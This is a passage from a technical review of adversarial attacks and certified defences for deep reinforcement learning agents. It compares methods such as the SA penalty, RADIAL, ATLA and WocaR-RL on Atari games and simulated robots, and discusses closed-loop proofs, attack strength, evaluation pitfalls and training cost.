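But the certificate compares a network's estimates, not the rewards the agent would collect. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal Q-function exactly. If each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.1, the real loss from this choice could be 0.7 instead of 0.5, and developers seldom know how large the errors are.

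Even with perfect Q-values, a second gap would remain, because an optimal Q-value is the return when the agent acts optimally from the next step onward, and an attacker can interfere at those steps too. If every choice loses at most 0.5, the total discounted loss is at most 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.99. In the collision-avoidance task, the agent receives 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision, so its return can't vary by more than 1.25. At γ = 0.99, a general limit on the loss per step would therefore have to be below 0.0125 in every state the attacked agent reaches to guarantee anything about the return.

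CARRL can nevertheless improve an agent's performance under attack. On CartPole, an ordinary DQN balanced the pole for the full 200 steps with exact observations but for only 105 steps on average under an attack of size 0.075. CARRL restored the full 200 when it allowed for errors up to 0.1. These results may be too favourable, because the attack pushed the observation towards one that would make an ordinary DQN take its worst action. An attacker who knew CARRL's rule could target the lower bounds instead.

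Allowing for too much error makes the agent overcautious. In the collision-avoidance task, the reward fell sharply once the allowance exceeded about 0.2, and at 2.0 the agent ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to the learned Q-function, because very cautious actions take the agent into states unlike those it trained on, where its Q-values are unreliable. The lower bounds on the network's outputs are still valid in those states, but choosing actions by them can make the agent behave worse.

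CARRL can use a different error allowance for each number in the observation, which suits a robot whose sensors differ in accuracy. For Gaussian sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest an allowance of two standard deviations, to account for the worst case with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to a single reading. If the errors are independent, a sensor has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying within this range for 200 readings in a row.

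### Proofs for the whole loop

Searching through possible episodes becomes harder with every step, but some closed-loop properties need a proof for only one step. Take the car described earlier, which corrects half of its observed offset from the centre of the lane while an attacker shifts the observation by up to 0.2. If the true offset is x and the attacker adds δ, the next offset is

x − ½(x + δ) = ½x − ½δ

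If x is between −0.2 and 0.2, the next offset is also in this range, since neither term can exceed 0.1 in size. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a car that starts in this range stays within 0.2 of the centre forever, under any sequence of attacks. The proof fails for the range −0.1 to 0.1, because one step can take the car from 0.1 to 0.15.

For more complicated systems, the region is usually the set of states where some function V is at most a threshold ρ. V is like a measure of energy and is zero at the point where the system should settle. For the car, V could be x² and ρ would be 0.04. The verifier has to prove that V is still at most ρ after one step from any state in the region.

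Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller and its function V together. Their certificate covers outside disturbances and errors in the model of the system. An altered observation can enter such equations as a disturbance, as it does for the car. Besides safety, they prove that V never rises by more than a specified amount per step. With one common choice of this amount, adding up the steps gives

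total squared error ≤ V(start) + g² × total squared disturbance

where the error is the output that the controller should keep small, and g limits how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. This is a guarantee about performance as well as safety, but it is not a guarantee about an arbitrary reward.

During training, PGD searches for combinations of state, disturbance and model error at which an inequality required by the proof fails or comes closest to failing, and the training loss includes these points. Once the sampled points satisfy the inequalities for several consecutive rounds, the program may enlarge the region from which it samples. After training, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN searches for the largest ρ for which it can prove the inequalities. The final guarantee comes from this verifier, so it does not depend on PGD finding every counterexample during training.

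Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on two systems and certified regions up to 78 times larger by volume than those from an older technique based on linear matrix inequalities. In a system with four state variables, a factor of 78 would correspond to a region about three times as wide in each direction. The older technique replaces every nonlinear part of the system with looser quadratic constraints, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN works directly on the known equations.

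The difference in verifiers probably explains why this approach succeeded while the Pong agent trained by gradient search had a certification rate of zero. Both agents trained on the inequality that their certificates had to prove. Branch and bound can repeatedly split the range of each input to a small control system, while Zhang and colleagues used one round of fast bounds on a much larger network. A slower verifier might certify some of the Pong agent's actions too.

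A closed-loop certificate is only as reliable as its equations, just as CAROL's is only as reliable as its learned model. If a real robot slips in a way that neither the equations nor the allowed model errors cover, the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover a tiny region around the point where the system should settle. Junnarkar and colleagues exclude this region because the verifier can only prove strict inequalities, which become equalities at that point.

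### How large a system a proof can cover

Developers can certify single actions for fairly large networks. The Atari networks used by Zhang and colleagues and by Oikarinen and colleagues take a single frame of 7,056 pixels as input and have three convolutional layers followed by two separate layers of 512 units. These dimensions imply about 22,000 ReLUs and 3.3 million weights. Fast bounds are accurate enough at this size only because training has kept them tight. The ordinarily trained networks that CARRL bounded were far smaller, down to two layers of four units for CartPole.

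Closed-loop proofs are harder to scale because they must cover a whole region of states, not just the small set of observations around one state. Dividing each state variable's range into ten gives 10,000 pieces for the four variables of CartPole and 100 billion for the 11 of Hopper. A verifier can use larger pieces where the proof is easy, but it must also cover possible disturbances and model errors. A controller with memory adds more variables because its internal state is part of the loop.

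## Attack tests and what the comparisons found

Few agents have a useful certified return, so researchers mostly compare training methods by attacked return. This comparison is informative only if the attacks are good at finding each agent's weaknesses.

### Test attacks from weak to strong

The weakest test adds random noise within the perturbation budget. Random errors in different sensors largely cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose errors that add up. If an action depends equally on all n numbers in the observation, the worst allowed change moves the action √(3n) times as far as uniform random noise typically does. This factor is about 7 for Walker2d, whose observation has 17 numbers, and about 34 for Humanoid, whose observation has 376.

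A critic-guided attack follows the gradient of the critic's value estimates, which the agent learned in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack's strength depends on the quality of the critic, which the finished agent no longer uses. Two agents that always act identically can therefore get different scores if one has a worse critic. With PPO, the attack also has the flaw, described earlier, of showing the agent a bad state instead of one that makes it act badly.

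The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. It searches for the allowed observation that changes the agent's action most, using the same measure of change as SA-PPO's penalty and the same noisy gradient search. Because the search maximizes only the size of the change in action, MAD can choose a harmless observation. In the earlier example of the car that corrects half of its observed offset, showing an offset of 0.3 or −0.1 changes the steering by the same amount, so MAD could choose either, although only −0.1 does harm.

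Robust Sarsa learns a new critic for the finished agent. (Sarsa is a standard learning rule named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) The attack has three steps:

1. Run the agent without an attack and record what happens.
2. Train a network Q(s, a) so that it matches the reward r plus γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the agent's actual next action.
3. At each step of the test, use the gradient of Q(s, μ(ŝ)), where μ(ŝ) is the agent's mean action on seeing ŝ, to find an observation that leads to a low-valued action.

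The training loss in step 2 also penalises the largest change in Q that a small change in the action can cause. Without this penalty, fitting errors may create narrow dips in the critic, and the attack would steer the agent towards actions whose Q-values are wrongly low.

Robust Sarsa's critic estimates the return if the agent acts normally after the current step, so the attack misses actions that are harmless now but leave the agent exposed to a later attack. A learned adversary, trained by reinforcement learning against the finished agent, can account for its own later attacks.

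The table shows the returns that Zhang and colleagues measured over 50 episodes, before learned adversaries were available. The budget was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other robots.

| Attack | PPO, Walker2d | PPO, Humanoid | PPO, Hopper | SA-PPO trained on bounds, Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,620 | 5,271 | 3,168 | 3,704 |
| Random noise | 4,480 | 5,648 | 2,915 | 3,709 |
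| Critic-guided | 4,589 | 5,495 | 1,799 | 3,698 |
| MAD | 4,469 | 1,140 | 1,505 | 3,443 |
| Robust Sarsa | 914 | 1,036 | 779 | 1,236 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 927 | 884 | 734 | 1,224 |

MAD barely affects the ordinary Walker2d agent but cuts the Humanoid agent's return by almost four fifths.

MAD is also a poor test of SA-PPO because the SA penalty trains the agent to resist this attack. On Hopper, the SA-PPO agent keeps 93% of its return under MAD but only 33% under Robust Sarsa.

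### Attacks that raise the return

The ordinary Humanoid agent earned more reward under either random noise or the critic-guided attack than without an attack. Sampling error could explain the gain under the critic-guided attack. The gain under random noise is about 2.5 standard errors, so the noise may really have helped.

An attack that changes actions without regard to their consequences can easily help a weak agent. Suppose an agent has four actions and chooses the right one in only 10% of states. If an attack always switches the agent's action to one of the other three at random, the agent will take the right action in 30% of states.

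In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found this effect in a benchmark of 192 combinations of agents, attacks and defences. They averaged each agent's return over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided that average by the unattacked return, so a score of 1 means no loss. Their PPO agent for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, scored 1.28 to 1.47 under three gradient attacks. They attribute these scores to poor training rather than robustness.

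Their PPO agent for a highway-driving task scored exactly 1.000 in every combination, including some with defences that badly distorted other agents' observations. This may be because its actions hardly depended on what it observed.

RoAd-RL tests only defences that filter the observations of ordinarily trained agents. Mohan and colleagues leave adversarial training and certified methods to future work. The best filter on LunarLander, a moving average over the last three observations, raised one agent's score against PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. However, the benchmark's attacks do not take the filter into account. An attacker who kept the same perturbation for three steps would get it through the moving average unchanged.

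### The same penalty with bounds or gradient search

Of the available comparisons, the one by Zhang and colleagues is the closest to a controlled one. They trained agents with the same SA penalty, computed either from bounds or by gradient search. The table gives the return under the strongest attack they tried, which is the lowest return over five attacks for PPO and DDPG, and the return under a 10-step PGD attack for DQN.

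| Algorithm and task | Budget | Gradient search | Bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.05 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 0.075 | 6,074 | 4,690 |
| DDPG, Ant | 0.2 | 2,007 | 1,820 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 0.075 | 1,609 | 1,202 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 423 | 1,000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | 1.5 | −12.1 | −12.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,210 | 1,986 |
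| DQN, Pong | 1/255 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 1/255 | 23.7 | 30.0 |
| DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,006 | 1,232 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 20,402 | 44,732 |

Training with gradient search did best on all three PPO tasks, while training with bounds did best on three of the four Atari games and tied on Pong. The DDPG results were mixed, and the differences on Ant and Reacher are small enough to be sampling error. Each PPO row describes a single agent, whereas each DDPG row describes the agent with the median attacked return among 11 training runs, so the DDPG comparison is less likely to depend on one lucky run.

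Loose bounds, which include changes that no real observation could cause, could explain part of this pattern. Humanoid has by far the largest observation of the robots, so its bounds have the most room to be loose, and it shows the largest lead for gradient search. InvertedPendulum has a very small observation, and bounds kept its agent at a perfect 1,000. But Walker2d doesn't fit this explanation, because gradient search led under PPO and bounds led under DDPG with the same budget.

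The Atari tests are also less demanding than the others. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on the bound-trained agents with 50 steps of PGD instead of 10, and the returns did not fall further. This makes it less likely that PGD stopped too early. But PGD doesn't plan ahead, so a learned adversary might do more damage.

Both versions of the penalty did better than naive adversarial training in all 12 comparisons. On BankHeist, a DQN trained with half its frames attacked scored 9 under PGD, compared with 56 for an ordinary DQN.

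The gradient search may have been weaker than Zhang and colleagues intended. Andam and colleagues report that the original code mistakenly multiplies the search's random noise by the step size one time too many. With a budget of 0.075 and ten search steps, the step size is 0.0075, so by their formula the noise would be more than 100 times too small. It would be even smaller early in training, when the budget is a fraction of its final value. With so little noise, the search could miss most of the penalty. If the published PPO agents were trained with this code, gradient search came out ahead even with the error.

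Andam and colleagues found that, during training, even a correct ten-step search found much smaller changes in action than the relaxation's bounds allowed. Power iteration found larger changes with a single step. It starts from a random direction and uses the gradient to turn it towards the direction in which the action changes fastest.

### How earlier agents did against learned adversaries

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper on ATLA used learned adversaries for testing as well as training. On Hopper, the naively trained agent lost most of its apparent robustness against them. SA-PPO's return under the learned adversary was 1,076, not far below the 1,224 and 1,403 measured in 2020 with Robust Sarsa and MAD. A penalty on every change of action seems to protect better against a new attacker than training on one particular attack does.

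On Ant, ATLA with memory and an SA penalty did better than SA-PPO. But the learned adversaries in the test were the same kind ATLA had trained against, which could favour ATLA even with freshly trained attackers.

### An evaluation with 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues compared both families in one code base, using PPO and the same small network for every agent. They trained each agent for 2 million steps and attacked it with 2,328 learned attackers:

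- 432 used Robust Sarsa.
- 600 used SA-RL, the kind of attacker in ATLA.
- 1,296 used PA-AD, the kind of attacker in PA-ATLA.

Testing one agent on one robot took about 1,380 CPU-hours. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 attackers.

Learned attackers are sensitive to their training settings, so it matters to test agents against many of them. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against agents from six training methods. The strongest 5% of combinations against each agent had little overlap with those against the other agents.

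The table gives the lowest return across all the attackers. The last five rows come from the RaC paper, in which Andam and colleagues tested more methods against the same attackers.

| Training method | HalfCheetah, budget 0.15 | Hopper, budget 0.075 | Walker2d, budget 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA penalty | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| WocaR-RL without SA penalty | −89 | 596 | 185 |
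| ATLA | 343 | 869 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

Among the five older methods, neither the bound-based nor the adversarial training methods did best on every task. On HalfCheetah, SA and RADIAL had about twice the return of PA-ATLA and more than ten times that of ATLA. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA had three times the return of the best older bound-based method. On Hopper, all five had returns between about 600 and 1,130.

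Combining bound-based methods made a much larger difference on Walker2d. Agents trained with RADIAL or the SA penalty alone earned about 400 to 550, while agents trained with both earned almost 4,000. Adding the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raised the lowest return on every robot, although the gain for RADIAL on Hopper was only 195.

The evaluation did not include similar combinations for adversarial training. Its ATLA agents had neither memory nor an SA penalty, although the 2021 results on Ant suggest that ATLA needs both. The 2026 figures therefore show that ATLA alone is weak, but not that the best adversarially trained agents are worse than the best bound-trained ones.

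Each of the two 2026 papers also reports that its new methods are the most robust on all three robots. In the combined results, Advis leads on Hopper, and RaC leads on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. WocaR-RL with the SA penalty, a combination from 2022, also beats Advis on those two robots. The Advis paper leaves out such combinations to isolate what each method contributes. The two papers give identical figures for SA, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, so the figures evidently describe the same agents and don't independently confirm each other.

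### No attack is always the strongest

In the Advis paper, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return in 10 of 18 cases, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in 1. In theory, a perfectly trained SA-RL attacker would be at least as strong as Robust Sarsa against agents without memory. But training an attacker by reinforcement learning is hard and can fail even when a strong attack exists.

PA-ATLA's results on Walker2d show how much the choice of attacks matters. Its lowest return was 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,737 under PA-AD. If Andam and colleagues had used SA-RL alone, PA-ATLA would have seemed the most robust of their six methods on this robot, with more than twice the return of Advis. But Robust Sarsa, a different kind of attack from the reinforcement learning attacker PA-ATLA had trained against, reduced its return to 1,624.

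More attackers probably bring diminishing gains. When Andam and colleagues attacked PA-ATLA agents with 7 to 56 randomly chosen settings for Robust Sarsa, none of the attacks was stronger than the best one from the full grid, though the results got closer to it as the number of settings grew. Even an exhaustive grid can miss kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

The averaging method can also hide failures. For each attacker, Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean return, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of episodes. An agent that earns 5,000 in 80% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a mean return of 4,000 but an interquartile mean of 5,000. A low interquartile mean is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, but an agent with a high one could still fail in up to a quarter of episodes.

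They also average over the worst few percent of attackers. On Walker2d, this changes the ranking, with Advis ahead when the average covers the worst 1% or 2% of attackers and the SA penalty ahead when it covers more. But such an average also depends on which attackers the test includes. If a developer doubled the number of attackers by adding useless ones, the worst 2% would include about 93 attackers instead of 47, and the agent would seem more robust. Adding useless attackers wouldn't change the minimum, which is also a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

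### Differences that can change the ranking

Changing the attack budget can change which of two methods scores higher. Under the Robust Sarsa attack on Walker2d, the SA agent scored 803 and RADIAL scored 543 at a budget of 0.05. At 0.1, the SA agent scored 107 and RADIAL scored 476.

The same budget may allow different physical changes for different agents. In the MuJoCo tests, the budget applies to normalised observations, in which each sensor reading is divided by its typical variation. If each agent uses statistics from its own training, a more active agent can face larger errors. Suppose a joint's speed has a standard deviation of 4 for a fast runner and 2 for a slow one. At ε = 0.05, the attacker can shift the fast runner's reading by 0.2 and the slow runner's by 0.1.

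The learning algorithm also affects which method does better. With PPO, the SA penalty did better than RADIAL on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa. When Andam and colleagues trained both with A3C, the SA agent earned a reward of 714 and the RADIAL agent 1,726 under the same type of attack with the same budget.

Results for the same method can also differ greatly between research groups. Under the strongest attack, a Walker2d agent trained on bounds with the SA penalty earned 2,076 in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 test, but only 401 in Andam and colleagues' 2026 test at the same attack budget. The later test used stronger attacks, but they don't explain the whole gap, because under Robust Sarsa alone the 2020 agent earned 2,168 and the 2026 agent earned 803. Andam and colleagues also used a newer version of the simulator and tried penalty weights only up to 0.1, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried weights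 up to 1. If the two programs scale the penalty in the same way, a higher weight might have made the 2026 agent more robust.

Published descriptions do not always match the code that produced the results. For WocaR-RL, Andam and colleagues found that the original code leaves out the weights for important states and computes the sets of actions an attacker could induce with a budget of 0.01 on every robot. Their version uses the full budget, which is 15 times larger on HalfCheetah. A larger budget makes these sets larger and the critic more pessimistic, which may help explain why WocaR-RL without the SA penalty did well in its original paper and badly in theirs.

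RADIAL's code reportedly uses a different PPO loss from the one in its paper, but the difference should be harmless. The code takes the highest loss over the lower bound, the upper bound and the normal value of the probability ratio. The loss is always highest at the lower bound for a good action and at the upper bound for a bad one, and these are the values the paper uses.

Training length and schedules also vary. Zhang and colleagues trained their PPO agents for 2 million steps on Hopper and Walker2d and 10 million on Humanoid, and their DQNs for 6 million frames. Andam and colleagues used 2 million steps throughout. The original ATLA code used the full perturbation budget from the start of training, but Andam and colleagues increased it gradually because they considered this important for convergence.

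Finally, papers differ in which of their trained agents they report. Zhang and colleagues give the median of 11 runs for DDPG. Andam and colleagues try many training settings and report the agent that does best under attack. Suppose the attacked returns of 72 agents are normally distributed around 3,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The median agent would then score about 3,000 and the best about 4,200. Reporting the best agent is reasonable, since a developer can also train many agents and keep one. But Andam and colleagues chose their agents using the same attackers that produced the published scores, so the agents would probably score somewhat lower against new attackers.

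## The cost in ordinary return and in computation

An agent trained for robustness may earn a lower return than an ordinary agent when nobody attacks it, and it usually takes longer to train. The apparent loss of return depends on which undefended agent it is compared with. An ordinary PPO agent on HalfCheetah earned 5,566 in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues and 7,117 in tests by Liang and colleagues, so comparisons of natural return are safest within a single paper.

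### Natural returns on games and robots

On Atari, Oikarinen and colleagues compared an undefended DQN with three kinds of verified training. Their SA-DQN agents trained on bounds.

| Game | DQN | RS-DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21.0 | 19.7 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 32.9 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 239 | 1,238 | 1,350 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 12,107 | 45,870 | 44,495 |

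SA-DQN lost 12% of its ordinary return on Freeway and 7% on BankHeist. Its gain on RoadRunner is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. RS-DQN lost 82% on BankHeist, but its figures come from an earlier paper with its own training program, which may explain part of the gap.

RADIAL-DQN lost almost no ordinary return, but the comparison favours it because it trained for longer. It started from the finished DQN, which had already been trained for 6 million steps, and continued for another 4.5 million.

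The results for robots vary more. The next table gives natural returns from Liang and colleagues, including agents trained against learned adversaries.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | 3,167 | 4,472 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,705 | 4,487 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 3,740 | 5,251 |
| ATLA | 6,157 | 3,291 | 3,842 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 3,449 | 4,178 |
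| WocaR-RL | 6,032 | 3,616 | 4,156 |

On HalfCheetah, ordinary return fell by 49% with SA-PPO, 34% with RADIAL, and 12% to 15% with the other three methods. On Ant, it fell by 25% with SA-PPO, 11% with RADIAL, 6% with ATLA and 4% with PA-ATLA. But every method improved return on Hopper. On Walker2d, return rose by 17% with RADIAL and fell by 14% with ATLA.

These figures don't show that adversarial training reduces ordinary return less than verified training does on HalfCheetah. The ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL agents had networks with memory, which may have helped them. RADIAL's returns are also almost identical to those in its original paper, so they probably come from the same agents. Compared with that paper's PPO agent, RADIAL lost 15% on HalfCheetah, less than half the loss in these figures.

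Zhang and colleagues compared undefended agents with agents trained on the SA penalty, computed either by gradient search or from bounds.

| Algorithm and task | Undefended | Gradient search | Bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 3,523 | 3,704 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,912 | 4,487 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 6,624 | 6,401 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 2,186 | 2,254 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 3,068 | 3,128 |
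| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 | 3,318 | 4,540 |
| DQN, Freeway | 34.0 | 33.9 | 30.0 |
| DQN, BankHeist | 1,308 | 1,245 | 1,235 |

The penalty raised the natural return by 21% to 26% on Humanoid and more than doubled it for the bound-trained DDPG agent on Walker2d. Naive adversarial training ruined the PPO agents but did less harm to the DDPG agents. With half the training steps attacked, DDPG's natural return stayed close to the undefended value on Ant (1,522) and Walker2d (1,818), and was 2,694 on Hopper. With all steps attacked, it fell to 973 on Hopper and 462 on Walker2d.

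### Why the return can fall

A penalty on changes of action can make the agent respond too weakly to what it observes. Suppose the best action equals the observed number x, which varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent's mean action is kx, so k should be 1. Let the ordinary loss be half the mean squared error, ½(1 − k)². An attacker who shifts x by ε shifts the action by kε, so the SA-PPO penalty is ½k²ε²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's random actions. With penalty weight κ, the total loss is lowest at

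k = 1/(1 + κε²/σ²)

The table gives k for σ = 0.1.

| Penalty weight κ | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With weight κ = 1 and budget ε = 0.1, the agent corrects only half as much as it should. Doubling the budget has the same effect as quadrupling the weight. Loose bounds also act like a larger budget. If the computed bounds allow twice the true shift, the agent learns the same k as it would for a budget of 2ε, even though the attacker is no stronger.

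SA-PPO's results on HalfCheetah fit this explanation, since an agent that responds weakly to its observations would earn about the same return with or without an attack. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-PPO earned 4,175 without an attack and between 4,169 and 4,179 under the MAD attack at budgets of 0.0375, 0.075 and 0.15. RADIAL's loss does not penalize harmless shifts, and its agent earned more without an attack but lost 15% of that return at the largest budget.

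Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a stricter loss for DQNs. It penalises the largest error the bounds allow in the chosen action's Q-value, as well as the largest change in every other action's Q-value, even if the agent's action would not change. On Freeway, the agent scored 21.75 both without an attack and under PGD attacks of up to 5/255, while RADIAL's usual loss gave a natural return of 33.2. On Pong it won by only 9.9 points on average. Both losses used interval bounds, so the lower returns came from what the stricter loss penalised.

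The evidence that loose bounds reduce natural return is mixed. On Freeway, the SA penalty barely reduced natural return with gradient search but reduced it by 12% with bounds, which suggests that loose bounds caused the loss. On RoadRunner, however, the agent trained with bounds had a higher natural return than the one trained with gradient search, 44,638 compared with 34,032.

A more direct test changes only how the bounds are computed. SA-DQN normally uses a relaxation tighter than plain intervals. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained it with plain intervals, it scored 0 on BankHeist without an attack, though it still won Pong by 21 points. RADIAL scored about the same on BankHeist with intervals (1,350) as with the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds (1,338). On RoadRunner, the tighter bounds lowered RADIAL's natural return from 44,495 to 35,240.

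Loose bounds can therefore ruin training with one loss but do little harm with another. This may be because RADIAL weights overlaps by the difference in value between actions, so a false overlap between two actions of nearly equal value adds little to its loss.

### Why the return can rise

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robust objective can help an agent learn a difficult task, and Humanoid is their strongest case. They first trained an ordinary PPO agent with published settings, and it earned a return of only about 2,000 after 10 million steps. A new search over settings led to lower learning rates and raised the return to about 5,000. SA-PPO earned high returns even with the original settings, so its penalty evidently made training less sensitive to the choice of settings.

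The same episode shows how a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate a gain. SA-PPO would have seemed to triple the return if compared with the first PPO agent. The remaining gain of 21–26% might also shrink with further tuning. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents of each kind and SA-PPO did consistently better.

The gains have been linked to large observations, such as those of Humanoid and Ant, but the Ant results show that size alone doesn't predict a gain. The SA penalty raised a DDPG agent's return on Ant from 1,487 to about 2,200, but the SA-PPO agent of Liang and colleagues earned 4,292, compared with 5,687 for ordinary PPO. The undefended DDPG agent was weak, so it had more room to improve. The largest losses are on HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO does very well.

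### How often attacks must happen for robustness to pay

A developer who expects few attacks may do better with an ordinary agent. Let N and A be an agent's average returns without and with an attack, and let p be the share of episodes that an attacker disturbs. If robust training lowers N but raises A, the robust agent earns more on average when

p > (N_ordinary − N_robust)/[(N_ordinary − N_robust) + (A_robust − A_ordinary)]

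On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15, Oikarinen and colleagues measured these returns:

| Agent | Natural return | Return under MAD | Break-even share of attacked episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 5,566 | 1,484 | – |
| SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,173 | 34% |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,009 | 25% |

At half the budget, ordinary PPO had a return of 5,179 under MAD, higher than either robust agent. Robust training would not be worthwhile there even if every episode came under this attack. On Hopper and Walker2d, both robust agents had higher natural returns than ordinary PPO, so robust training would be worthwhile even without attacks.

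The break-even share depends on the baseline and the attack. We can repeat the calculation with the HalfCheetah results of Liang and colleagues, whose ordinary agent was better. The last column uses each agent's lowest return under five kinds of attack, including learned adversaries.

| Agent | Break-even share under MAD | Break-even share under the strongest attack tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SA-PPO | 66% | 52% |
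| RADIAL-PPO | 53% | 42% |
| ATLA | 20% | 23% |
| PA-ATLA | 17% | 16% |
| WocaR-RL | 21% | 18% |

Stronger attacks lower both agents' returns, so the share can move either way. The ordinary agent earned 1,836 under MAD but −660 under a learned adversary, which makes robustness more valuable. ATLA's share still rises slightly because its return also falls sharply, from 5,790 to 2,576. These may not be the worst attacks, since an ATLA agent without memory fell to 343 on this robot in Andam and colleagues' later evaluation. The 23% figure may therefore be too favourable to ATLA.

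The calculation also assumes that attacks happen at a fixed rate and that only the average return matters. An attacker who can test the agent first may attack a fragile one more often. If one bad episode can destroy a robot or injure someone, a developer may reasonably accept a lower average return to prevent it, even when attacks are rare.

### Setting the budget, its schedule and the penalty

Training with too large a perturbation budget makes the agent respond less to changes in its input, as in the one-number example. It can also let an attacker make one state look like another that needs a different action, a problem that no penalty weight can solve.

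Most methods increase the perturbation budget gradually, so that the agent finds good actions before the penalty stabilises them. The next table gives the schedules that Zhang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues used.

| Method | Ordinary training first | Budget rising | Full budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA-PPO | none | first 75% of training | last 25% |
| SA-DDPG | 1 million steps | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
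| SA-DQN | 1.5 million steps | 4 million | 0.5 million |
| RADIAL-DQN | 6 million steps | 4 million | 0.5 million |
| RADIAL-A3C | 20 million steps | 6.7 million | 3.3 million |

SA-DQN trains at the full perturbation budget for only a twelfth of its steps. Liang and colleagues also phase in WocaR-DQN's worst-case term, leaving it out for the first 2 million steps and then raising its weight exponentially to 0.5 over the next 4 million.

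A larger penalty weight gives tighter certificates but lowers performance, as Zhang and colleagues note for SA-PPO. Liang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between natural and worst-case value for WocaR-RL. Andam and colleagues use an adaptive weight, which requires choosing a limit on the estimated loss of return instead of choosing the weight itself.

Oikarinen and colleagues varied RADIAL's safety margin, another setting that controls how strict the loss is. The margin is a fraction c of the difference in Q-value between two actions.

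| c | BankHeist, natural | BankHeist, PGD at 5/255 | RoadRunner, natural | RoadRunner, PGD at 5/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1,348 | 1,114 | 20,385 | 11,220 |
| 0.5 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 44,495 | 23,820 |
| 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

With the strictest margin, the RoadRunner agent collapsed, as described earlier, and the BankHeist agent lost a third of its natural return. On RoadRunner, the loosest margin also cut natural return by more than half, so relaxing the loss doesn't reliably recover ordinary performance. Some of this may be variation between training runs, which can't be measured with only one agent per setting.

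Oikarinen and colleagues had not tuned c before these tests. They tuned the weight κ for their DQNs only on Pong, then used the same value for the other games. Pong is a poor game for detecting a loss of natural return, because many different agents reach the maximum score of 21.

### Computing time

Zhang and colleagues combined interval and backward bounds, which gives tighter bounds than intervals alone but takes a few times as much computation as a forward pass. Gradient search needs a forward and a backward pass at every search step, so it doesn't necessarily take less computation than the bounds. On one graphics processor, their ordinary DQN took about 15 hours to train, SA-DQN with gradient search 40 hours, and SA-DQN with bounds 50 hours.

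The extra computation is less noticeable for simulated robots, because the networks are small and in many tasks the simulator takes up most of the training time. Ten steps of gradient search therefore don't make training ten times as long. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a RADIAL agent for 4.1 million steps in about 1.5 hours on a desktop processor, roughly two thirds of the time SA-PPO took.

On Atari, the RADIAL paper reports training times of 17 hours for RADIAL-DQN, including the initial ordinary training, and 35 hours for SA-DQN on the same hardware. It also describes RADIAL as about six times faster to train. If that figure covers only the robust stage, the stage took about 6 hours and the ordinary training about 11. A robust step would then have taken less time than an ordinary one, which interval bounds cannot explain. Other settings must account for some of the saving. For example,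 RADIAL's program updates the network only once every eight steps.

RADIAL-DQN trained in less time than SA-DQN but used more experience, 10.5 million steps in total compared with 6 million. The extra steps matter little in a fast simulator, but they would matter if each step required a real robot to move.

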